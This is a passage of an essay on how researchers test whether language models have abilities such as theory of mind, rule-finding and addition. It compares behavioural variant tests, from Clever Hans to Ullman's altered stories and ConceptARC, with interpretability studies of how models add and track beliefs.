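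One kind appeals to fragile performance. If a student who seems to understand arithmetic does no better than chance on other teachers' tests, his tutor should suspect cheating or memorisation. Grzankowski and his co-authors accept this reasoning but say that it is easy to misapply to LLMs, because people also make odd mistakes at things they are able to do. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark. LLMs have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is her son. When the riddle was changed so that the boy's mother was dead, they still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

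The comparison shows that capable systems sometimes fail, but we also need to know how often. If 10% of people and 80% of models got the altered riddle wrong, the models' failures would still be fairly strong evidence that they were not reasoning about it as people do. *Deflating Deflationism* allows that people may get this riddle wrong less often than LLMs.

Before we can estimate how often a system with the capacity would fail, we also have to decide what counts as a failure, which depends on which human habits are part of the capacity and which merely accompany it. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. A system that felt no discomfort would differ from us, but we might not want to deny that it had beliefs.

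The other kind of objection appeals to causal history, meaning how a model was trained or how it computes its answers. Some sceptics say that an LLM only predicts the next token, so we need not suppose that it reasons. The reply is that both descriptions can be true. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and we can explain what a person does both by their beliefs and by their neurons. Calling a model a next-token predictor also tells us very little about what it will do. The label fits models with and without theory of mind equally well, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it gives no evidence either way.

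More specific facts about training can matter a great deal, and *Deflating Deflationism* accepts this for one case. If a model reports having conscious experiences, its training on people's descriptions of their own experiences is probably enough to explain the report. A model without consciousness would likely say the same thing, so the report is poor evidence of consciousness. A pass on a contaminated test is poor evidence of theory of mind for the same reason.

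A stronger objection from causal history is that LLMs have the wrong kind of history to understand anything. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text cannot reflect any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and his co-authors answer that a model might learn to represent people's intentions in order to predict what they write, or when developers train it to give answers that people prefer. They add that cognitive scientists disagree about what kind of history understanding requires. These replies show that the objection is unproven, but not that LLMs have learned to represent anyone's intentions.

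The four call their position "modest inflationism". It covers states such as beliefs and desires, which some philosophers define in undemanding terms, and it advises much more caution about consciousness. One of the definitions they use comes from Jerry Fodor, who defines a belief as an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour. Under this definition, a long and sensible conversation can justify ascribing beliefs to a model, but whether the model has them depends on what happens inside it.

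## Can further tests of behaviour reveal the process?

In 1904, crowds gathered in a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse called Clever Hans answer questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to read, spell, add and work out dates. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explains how he found out what the horse was really doing. He relied only on the horse's behaviour, changing the conditions of the test and counting right answers.

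Pfungst first checked whether Hans did better when the questioner knew the answer, which should make no difference to a horse that can read or add. Hans looked at cards with numbers on them and tapped out what he saw. When the questioner knew the number, Hans got 98% of 42 cards right. When nobody present knew it, he got 8% of 49 right. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the men knew the answers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that the difference could not be explained by Hans being tired or upset during one of them.

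Hans evidently needed something from the questioner. Von Osten thought the horse could hear him silently pronouncing the question in his head, but Pfungst found that Hans did just as well when the questioner did not ask the question at all. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right (6%) when he could hear the questioner but not see him, compared with 89% of 56 when the questioner stepped into view. Hans wore the blinders both times, so discomfort could not explain his failures.

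The result depended on the size of the blinders. With a smaller pair, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peeped round the edge, and Hans answered most of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone, so he would not have seemed to need a visual signal.

Pfungst eventually spotted the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten involuntarily jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could make Hans tap any number by giving it deliberately, and make him fail by suppressing it.

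Nobody examined the horse's brain. Pfungst's explanation leaves out a good deal, such as how Hans's eyes picked up tiny movements, but it accounts for his right and wrong answers and settles whether he could add. Someone who thinks we must know the process behind a score can accept behavioural evidence like this, so that requirement is not by itself a reason to look inside a model.

Hans was an easy case in one respect, because his shortcut relied on a signal from someone else, which Pfungst could block. A language model's shortcut would depend on what it had already learned, which researchers can't block in the same way. They have to write questions for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

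### Changes that defeat a shortcut

Suppose a passage gives the release dates of two films and the question is which came out earlier. A model might compare the dates, or it might pick a film without using the word "earlier". *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) replaced "earlier" with "later". A model that compares the dates will get both versions right, but a model that ignores the word will give the same answer to both, so one answer will be wrong.

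To test for a shortcut, researchers guess what it is and then change the questions in a way that a system with the capacity could handle but the shortcut could not. People must also be able to handle the change. Ray Choudhury and colleagues include these conditions in their definition of human-level competence at a task. The system must do the task correctly, rely mainly on information that a competent person would consider relevant, and keep doing so when the questions change in ways that do not trouble people. The models they tested are now very old. The larger ones were more likely to use the right information when comparing things, but still seemed to have learned particular wordings rather than how to compare.

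Ullman's altered stories of 2023 are the best-known use of this method on theory of mind. In the original story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she cannot see into. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of", which is correct. But a model that always repeated the label would also be correct. So Ullman changed the story in ways that should stop Sam from believing the label:

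| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

He found similar mistakes in stories about moved objects. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved it himself.

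Not all the results were so clear. When the transparent-bag story ended with "She loves eating" instead, the model gave the correct answer, "popcorn", the higher probability, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had originally reported a wrong answer here too, but found that an accidental double space in his first version had made "chocolate" more likely. This is a sign that the model's answers depended on things that have nothing to do with Sam, and a reason not to conclude much from one wording of one story. A larger test by Natalie Shapira and colleagues confirmed the weakness on transparent containers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of those questions right.

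### Why did the models fail?

A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tried to find the step by adding one small piece of information to a story at a time. In their stories, a character is delighted to find a transparent container of, for example, ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. They used fourteen such stories and ran each version twenty times. If stating an inference in the story makes the model succeed, it had probably been failing to make that inference itself.

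| Version of the story | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. GPT-4 improved only when told that someone who looks at a see-through container recognises what is in it. The extra words alone do not explain the improvement, because GPT-4 scored only 27% on an almost identical version about recognising the label. GPT-4 was therefore not just repeating the label, since it could disregard it when the story included what the character had recognised.

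*Understanding Large Language Models* takes this to mean that the models, never having seen a transparent bag, lacked knowledge of the world rather than the ability to represent beliefs. I think Pi and colleagues are right to be more cautious, because working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind. The sentence that raised the score to 90% comes close to stating the character's belief. GPT-4 often could not work out a belief, though it could use one it had been given.

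Pi and colleagues also mention that people did relatively poorly on the transparent-container task in another study. If so, the change makes the task harder for people, and a model's failure on the task is weaker evidence against the model than Ullman assumed.

### Do the answers fit together?

Researchers can also test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, without comparing them with a person's. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that theory of mind is a theory in the ordinary sense, a single account of how beliefs and desires cause actions. A system that has such a theory should apply it in unfamiliar settings and be able to reason from mental states to actions and back.

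One test uses two matching sets of stories. In the first, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a basket about fifty steps away, and each contains apples, oranges or both. The model reads what he likes and what he believes is in each container, then predicts which he will open. In the second, he is at a film festival and must choose between a film that starts in five minutes and one that starts in ninety, each of which is action, romance or both. Each of the 243 versions of the fruit story has a counterpart about films, so a system with one general theory should make matching predictions for each pair.

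Within each setting, GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a model of full human reasoning than with simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or effort. But its predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48, so one set accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. When GPT-4o had to infer Jason's beliefs and desires from his action, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires. Its inferences from actions also often failed to match its predictions of actions. If it infers that Jason crossed the room because he dislikes apples, it should also predict that someone who dislikes apples would cross the room, but it often did not make such predictions.

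This comes closer to testing a process than a list of altered stories does, and it does not penalise a model for having an unusual theory of mind. However, the two settings match only if getting the preferred option is equally inconvenient in both. Someone who would cross a room for an orange might not wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance, so a sensible person could also make different predictions for the two settings. Muchovej and colleagues expected near-perfect correlations but report no human scores for comparison. They also tested only one model, from May 2024, so the result may not hold for the frontier models that now match people on many theory-of-mind tests.

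### Right answers from unintended rules

Erlwanger discovered Benny's rules by asking him about them, and researchers can do the same with a model. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are about simple ideas such as inside and outside, or same and different. Solvers had to state their rule as well as produce the grid.

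The models received the puzzle grids as tables of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed a complicated rule about the second smallest of the least frequent numbers, which happened to give the right answer.

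| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

Judging by correct grids alone, o3 was slightly better than people, but it seems to have relied on the intended idea less often. The size of this gap is uncertain. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the unintended share of people's rules for correct grids would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. It is unlikely that all of them were unintended, but some probably were. People also saw pictures instead of numbers, so colour codes could not mislead them.

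A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the grids followed from the stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules a useful guide, but a model could have found the answer another way and then described a rule that fitted it. We can test a stated rule by changing the puzzle. If a model is sorting shapes by colour number, its answers should change when we renumber the colours.

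They also ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, and its rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model may therefore have no single process for a puzzle. If so, any account of how it produces its answers has to be statistical, and even a careful study of one run could be misleading.

In the same experiment, a score also understated what the model could do. When o3 worked from pictures, it got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. The score alone would not have shown that o3 could find the rule for some of the puzzles it failed.

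Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models with a different method. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind. Each puzzle has ten test grids, because a solver using a rule that fits only by coincidence will probably get at least one wrong. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

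If a model either found the right rule and applied it perfectly or got every grid wrong, an average of 63% would mean that it solved 63% of the puzzles completely. If it had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would solve about 1% of the puzzles completely. The real figure is in between. In some of the puzzles it didn't completely solve, the model must have had a rule that was only partly right, but in others it may have had the right rule and copied a square wrongly. A person filling in ten grids would also make some slips. The models tested all have public weights, so these scores are not the limit of what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

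### When familiar text points the wrong way

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the method to arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed, which should not happen to anyone who knows how to solve the problem. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced performance by up to 65%. In a problem about picking kiwis, the remark that five of them were rather small led some models to subtract five. A schoolchild might make the same mistake, because facts in word problems are usually there for a reason, but that does not explain why models fail when only the numbers are new.

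Mirzadeh and his colleagues looked for failures that a shortcut would explain, but researchers can also look for successes that a shortcut would not explain. Emily Bender and colleagues' phrase "stochastic parrot" has become a popular label for the view that language models only recombine patterns of words. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this view by describing invented languages to GPT-4o and three other models. They gave the models no example sentences and chose rules that make the right answer look very unlike ordinary text.

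One set of prompts listed letter pairs that are rare in English, then asked for a story either in a language made of these pairs or in ordinary English. The rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story in the invented language and 0.2% in its typical English story, so it was following the instruction, not just echoing the list. Another task asked for a translation that followed about fifteen rules at once. A harder version replaced letters with digits and punctuation, so that the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 sometimes produced exact translations when it could reason at length before answering. On the harder version, its typical answer scored 0.65 for similarity to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

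Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. So the models, at least those that succeeded, are very unlikely to have memorised the answers, which would be the crudest explanation of how they work. The search does not show what they were doing instead, and Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim that it does.

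### What happens after a test is published

A new model's training data may well include Ullman's paper. If the model says that Sam knows what is in the transparent bag, it may have learned to handle transparent bags without getting any better at reasoning about what people can see. Ullman held back his method of generating stories for this reason. A pass on the published stories is now weaker evidence of that ability than it would have been in 2023.

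This is a serious problem for any fixed list of variants, and it affects ConceptARC too, since its original puzzles have been public since 2023. Researchers can respond by testing models whose training ended before the variants appeared, or by generating new questions for each test. But generated questions recombine a limited set of parts. Mondorf and colleagues build each puzzle from a layout, a rule for choosing objects and an action to perform on them, and a model trained on enough of these puzzles could learn the parts. Such training doesn't always succeed, since two specialised networks that they trained from scratch on generated puzzles got only 18% and 7% of the grids right.

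Inventing a new kind of change to the story is more useful than producing more examples of an old one. A model that had learned only about transparent bags would have no particular advantage if Sam instead felt the popcorn through a cloth bag or heard it rattle. Publishing the altered stories weakens the evidence from passes much more than the evidence from failures. If a model has trained on thousands of altered stories and still gets a new one wrong, we have more reason to doubt it than before.

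### Can any number of tests single out one process?

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli raised a more basic objection in research on chimpanzees. In experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant rival could not see. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied in 2003 that this preference, which seems to show that the chimpanzees knew what the rival could see, could also come from a rule about behaviour, such as staying away from food that a rival has been facing. A chimpanzee that reasons about what others see has to start from the same visible cues, and it could make its prediction from those cues alone. They argued that more experiments of the same kind could not settle the matter, since all of them supply such cues.

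The objection applies equally to language models. For any finite list of questions, one could write a set of rules that gives the same answers as a system that tracks beliefs. If the system passes another test, one can add a rule to match its answers.

However, adding a rule after seeing a result is much easier than predicting the result. Someone who thinks a model tracks beliefs can say in advance how it will answer a story about a rattling bag. Someone who thinks it has a collection of rules about labels and containers has to say either that it will fail or that it happens to have a rule for this story too. If the model keeps passing tests that the known rules do not cover, the second explanation depends on more and more luck and becomes less probable. The objection shows that we can never rule out every collection of rules, but we do not need to rule out explanations that have become very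 improbable.

Povinelli and Vonk themselves suggested a better kind of experiment, building on an idea of Cecilia Heyes. An animal learns by using two unfamiliar visors that one is see-through and the other is not, and researchers then watch how it treats a person wearing each. It has never seen how people behave in these visors, so it has no rule about their behaviour to rely on. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a similar experiment with great apes, using a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Apes that had found it was opaque expected a person behind it to have missed what happened on the other side, while apes that had found they could see through it did not. One could try this with a language model by inventing a material, describing only what the reader can see through it, and asking what a character standing behind it believes.

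Errors and limits can also distinguish between processes that give the same right answers. Hans became less accurate towards evening. Failing light should have little effect on mental arithmetic, but it makes a small movement of the head harder to see. When Pfungst asked Hans which days certain dates fell on, without knowing the answers himself, the horse got 4 of 14 right. A keeper who was present turned out to know the answers to those four.

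Language models make characteristic errors too. For their 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely piece of English and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A program that replaced each letter mechanically would do equally well on both, so GPT-4 was evidently relying partly on which words usually come next. Zimmerman and colleagues found a milder effect of the same kind in Qwen3. When it had been shown the list of rare letter pairs but was told to write ordinary English, about 2% of the pairs in its typical story were rare, compared with none when it had not been shown the list. These errors show that the models follow instructions but are also pulled towards familiar or recent text.

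Behavioural tests could not distinguish two processes that gave the same answers, made the same errors and took the same time. A more common difficulty is that researchers can test only for processes they have thought of. Pfungst had few to consider, because Hans had to be getting his signal through one of his senses. If blinders had made no difference, Pfungst planned to test his hearing, then his sense of smell and his skin. Nobody can list the possibilities this way for a language model, which might have picked up any regularity in an enormous amount of text. Ullman suspected that GPT-3.5 was following the label because the idea is obvious, but no one would guess that a model was sorting shapes by the numbers that stood for their colours. Beger and colleagues learned of that rule only because it was stated in the model's output.

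## What has looking inside models added to their scores?

Researchers can also study directly how a model produces its answers, by examining and altering its internals. This is called mechanistic interpretability, and it is much easier with a neural network than with a brain because researchers can record every number the network computes on the way to an answer. They can then change a few of those numbers and run the network again on the same question to see whether the answer changes.

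Most language models are transformers, which turn each token of a text into a long list of numbers and revise these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which transform the information at a single position.

Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to read a fact off a model's internal numbers. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with false-belief stories on two small models, in which probes could separately read off what the main character believed and what was true. But a probe may find information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples the word the letters spelled, but that would not show that the pond represents the word.

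To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they switch off some parts and see which answers get worse, much as Pfungst did when he fitted Hans with blinders. In activation patching, they run the model on two different questions and copy some of the numbers the model computes in one run into the other. If the answer changes, the copied numbers carried information the model uses.

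### Adding round a clock

The most complete explanations are of networks that do only one simple thing. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. Three hours after ten is one, because we start again after 12. Their network started again after 113 numbers, so there were 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113). They trained it on 30% of these, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

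The network had never seen those other questions, so we know from the score alone that it was not looking up stored answers. Nanda and colleagues could also test it on every possible question, so anyone who only wanted to know whether it would get modular sums right didn't need to look inside it.

What they found inside was a method that treats numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is an angle of $w = 30°$, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

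$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For $a = 10$ and $b = 3$, the first gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°.

The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a rating of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, and chooses the answer with the highest rating. A cosine is at its largest, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only for the right answer. But the answers on either side, 12 and 2, get 0.87, so the right answer wins by very little. The network increases the margin by repeating the calculation with several multiples of the basic angle and adding up the ratings. On our clock, we could use 30° and 150°:

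| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Rating with 30° | Rating with 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now wins by 1 instead of 0.13. Nanda and colleagues' network used five multiples of its basic angle, which was 360°/113.

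They got their first clue from the numbers inside the network, which rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. A sum of five such cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's ratings. To test the explanation, they removed parts of the ratings, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five waves made the network clearly worse. When they removed everything except the five, the error measure used in training fell by 70%, so most of what they had removed seems to have been noise.

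### A method that the score did not reveal

The network soon got all its training questions right, but it did badly on other questions until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its score on them rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this pattern grokking. Someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network had merely memorised answers until then.

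Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been learning the general method for most of that time. For the first 1,400 passes it only memorised. Over the next 8,000, the general method gradually formed alongside the memorised answers. They could tell because removing the five waves did more and more damage to the network's answers to its training questions. Training also penalised large weights, the adjustable values in a network, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does. The penalty therefore eventually removed the memorised answers, and the test score jumped only during that removal. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that had been hampering the general method.

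Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use this case to argue that a model can fail a test because one process gets in the way of another. They compare the model to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test because words from her other language interfere. But the child already knows the words, whereas for much of this period the network's general method was still forming and it got most new questions wrong. If having a capacity means reliably giving right answers, the network did not have it yet.

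### Two methods with the same accuracy

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers. They reported that networks that could make full use of attention mostly learned the method above, which they call the Clock, while networks with little or no use of attention mostly learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

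A Pizza network also places the numbers round a circle, but then finds the point halfway between the two it is adding. On an ordinary clock, 10 and 3, 5 and 8, and 12 and 1 all add up to one o'clock. The halfway points of these pairs lie on one straight line through the centre of the clock. Pairs that add up to two o'clock have halfway points on a different line. The network can therefore work out the answer from the line, or thin slice of the pizza, that contains the halfway point.

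This method can't distinguish between the sums of pairs that sit on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another.

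Networks of both types reached 100% accuracy, so no one could have told them apart by counting right answers. But they differed in how strongly they favoured the right answer. A Pizza network favoured it less when the two numbers were nearly opposite each other, whereas a Clock network's preference did not depend on how far apart the numbers were. The outputs therefore contained some evidence of how the networks worked, but the accuracy score left it out.

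Later researchers dispute that there were ever two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found the same pattern of halfway points in both published networks. They conclude that a true Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, though they differ in detail.

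Whoever is right, these networks can do modular addition. They all get the sums right by a general method, and we can be sure of that without knowing whether there are one or two such methods. Someone who refused to credit them with this capacity until we had identified the process would have changed their mind in 2023 and might now have to change it back, even though the networks had not changed.

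### How do language models add?

These small networks learned only modular addition, while a language model has to learn addition along with everything else in its training data. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

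Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number partly by its position on a line, which reflects its size, and partly by its positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so it records the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The researchers argue that the models add by a version of the Clock method. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the end of the question, neurons in the middle layers build the helix position of the total, and neurons in the later layers turn this into an answer.

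They tested the first part of this explanation by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on two sums that differed only in the first number. In one run, they replaced the model's internal record of that number with the helix position their formula gave for the first number in the other sum. At the most effective layer, this moved the model towards the other sum's answer about 86% as much as copying the whole record from the other run did. With a formula that used powers of the number instead of circles, the figure was only 37%. However, they could not isolate the step in which the neurons combine the two angles. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama, which was by far the best at adding and probably uses a modified method.

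In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia, along with two Llama 3 models, but came to a different conclusion. They argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than a single algorithm. When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as the first number being even. No single neuron picks out 158, but their small effects add up to favour it.

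Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one type of rule, accuracy on the questions it covered fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and fell by less on other questions. The drop was no larger partly because several other rules also support each answer.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the total ends in 5 implements a narrow rule, but it also detects a position on the circle of ten. Nikankin and colleagues consider circular patterns like these only part of the explanation. The remaining disagreement is partly about when a collection of rules is organised enough to count as an algorithm.

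In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Neither result is enough alone, but a total somewhere in the low nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. Some of the same components were active when the model had to add without seeing a written sum, such as when it predicted which year a numbered volume of a journal came out.

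When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens, the method taught in school. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to add in some other way. An interviewer who questioned this model as Erlwanger questioned Benny would have misidentified its method.

### Is this adding?

If being able to add means reliably getting the right total for numbers below 100, whether or not the method resembles ours, then Llama3.1-8B can very nearly add and GPT-J is rather unreliable. We know this from their scores on all 10,000 sums, whichever account of their method is correct.

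If being able to add means having a method that works for numbers of any length, as column addition does, neither the scores on two-digit sums nor the studies of the models' internals show that these models can add. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, which gives some reason to doubt that its method extends to them. These models also take in a number such as 226 as a single token, so they cannot easily work through it digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues say that a model that reads each digit separately might add in another way. We can find out whether a model can add longer numbers by testing it on them, without looking inside it.

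A collection of heuristics that always gave the right answer would be a perfectly good way of adding, although the word "heuristics" makes it sound like a trick. An estimate and a last digit are each partial information, but together they give the exact answer whenever the estimate is close enough. GPT-J's heuristics are a poor way of adding because they fail on one sum in five.

### Keeping track of who knows what

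Theory of mind is a harder case than addition, because everyone agrees what addition is and we can check every answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked for the process a model uses to answer questions about very simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Nobody else can see into either container. The model has to say what one of them believes is in the bottle or the cup, or answer "unknown" if that person could not know.

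Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B labels the people, containers and drinks by the order in which they appear. Bob, the bottle and beer are labelled first, and Carla, the cup and coffee second. Beside each drink, the model stores the labels of the person and container that go with it. If the question is what Carla believes is in the cup, the model uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the drink's label, "second drink". It then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, where one half stays with the coat and the owner uses the other half to retrieve it.

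Their best test of this explanation used two stories. The answer to the first was "coffee". The second story put the people and containers in the opposite order and used new drinks, and its answer was "tea". They copied the model's internal numbers from the end of the second story's question into its run on the first story. Copying them in the late layers made the model answer "tea", because it had already retrieved that word by then. Copying them in the middle layers made it answer "beer", which was not the right answer to either question.

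This result would be strange if the explanation were wrong. In the middle layers, the copied numbers contain only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. Completing a familiar pattern of words would not lead a model to answer "beer". The result was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

Some of the stories also state that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model then uses another lookback to update what it has stored about Bob with information about Carla's actions. The researchers changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink by copying in the model's internal numbers from a story in which one person could see the other. They are less certain what information this step retrieves.

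The study makes it much more likely that the model was keeping track of what each person knew, at least in these stories. It does not measure how often the model manages this, because Prakash and colleagues used only stories that it had answered correctly. In the restaurant story, Bob and Carla each know about one container and may not know about the other, but nobody has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in another set of stories, BigToM. Their own stories state outright who can see whom, whereas GPT-4's difficulty with transparent containers was in working out what a character would learn by looking. This mechanism does not explain how a model would do that.

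### A mechanism that is not only for minds

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, handle stories about false beliefs. They tested whether the model had circuitry specialised for other minds, had memorised how such stories usually go, or was using something more general. They found two groups of attention heads that together determine the model's answer. The first registers when a representation differs from the current state of the world, and the later group retrieves the answer.

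A belief is only one kind of representation. If someone photographs a cat on a chair and the cat then moves to the sofa, the photograph still shows it on the chair, just as a person who left the room before it moved still believes it is there. Sahin and colleagues found that the first group of heads contributes to problems about outdated photographs as well as outdated beliefs, and even to problems that do not use ordinary language.

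Whether this finding lowers our opinion of the model depends on what we wanted the false-belief score to measure. The finding weakens the case that the model has, as people seem to, a distinct capacity that concerns only agents, although Sahin and colleagues leave open that it also has some computations specific to beliefs. But it supports the claim that the model can keep what a character believes separate from what is true, and use the right one to answer. I think a short test with right and wrong answers is more naturally read as measuring this second ability. The finding also makes memorised stories a less plausible explanation, since a memorised story about a mistaken person would not help with a photograph.

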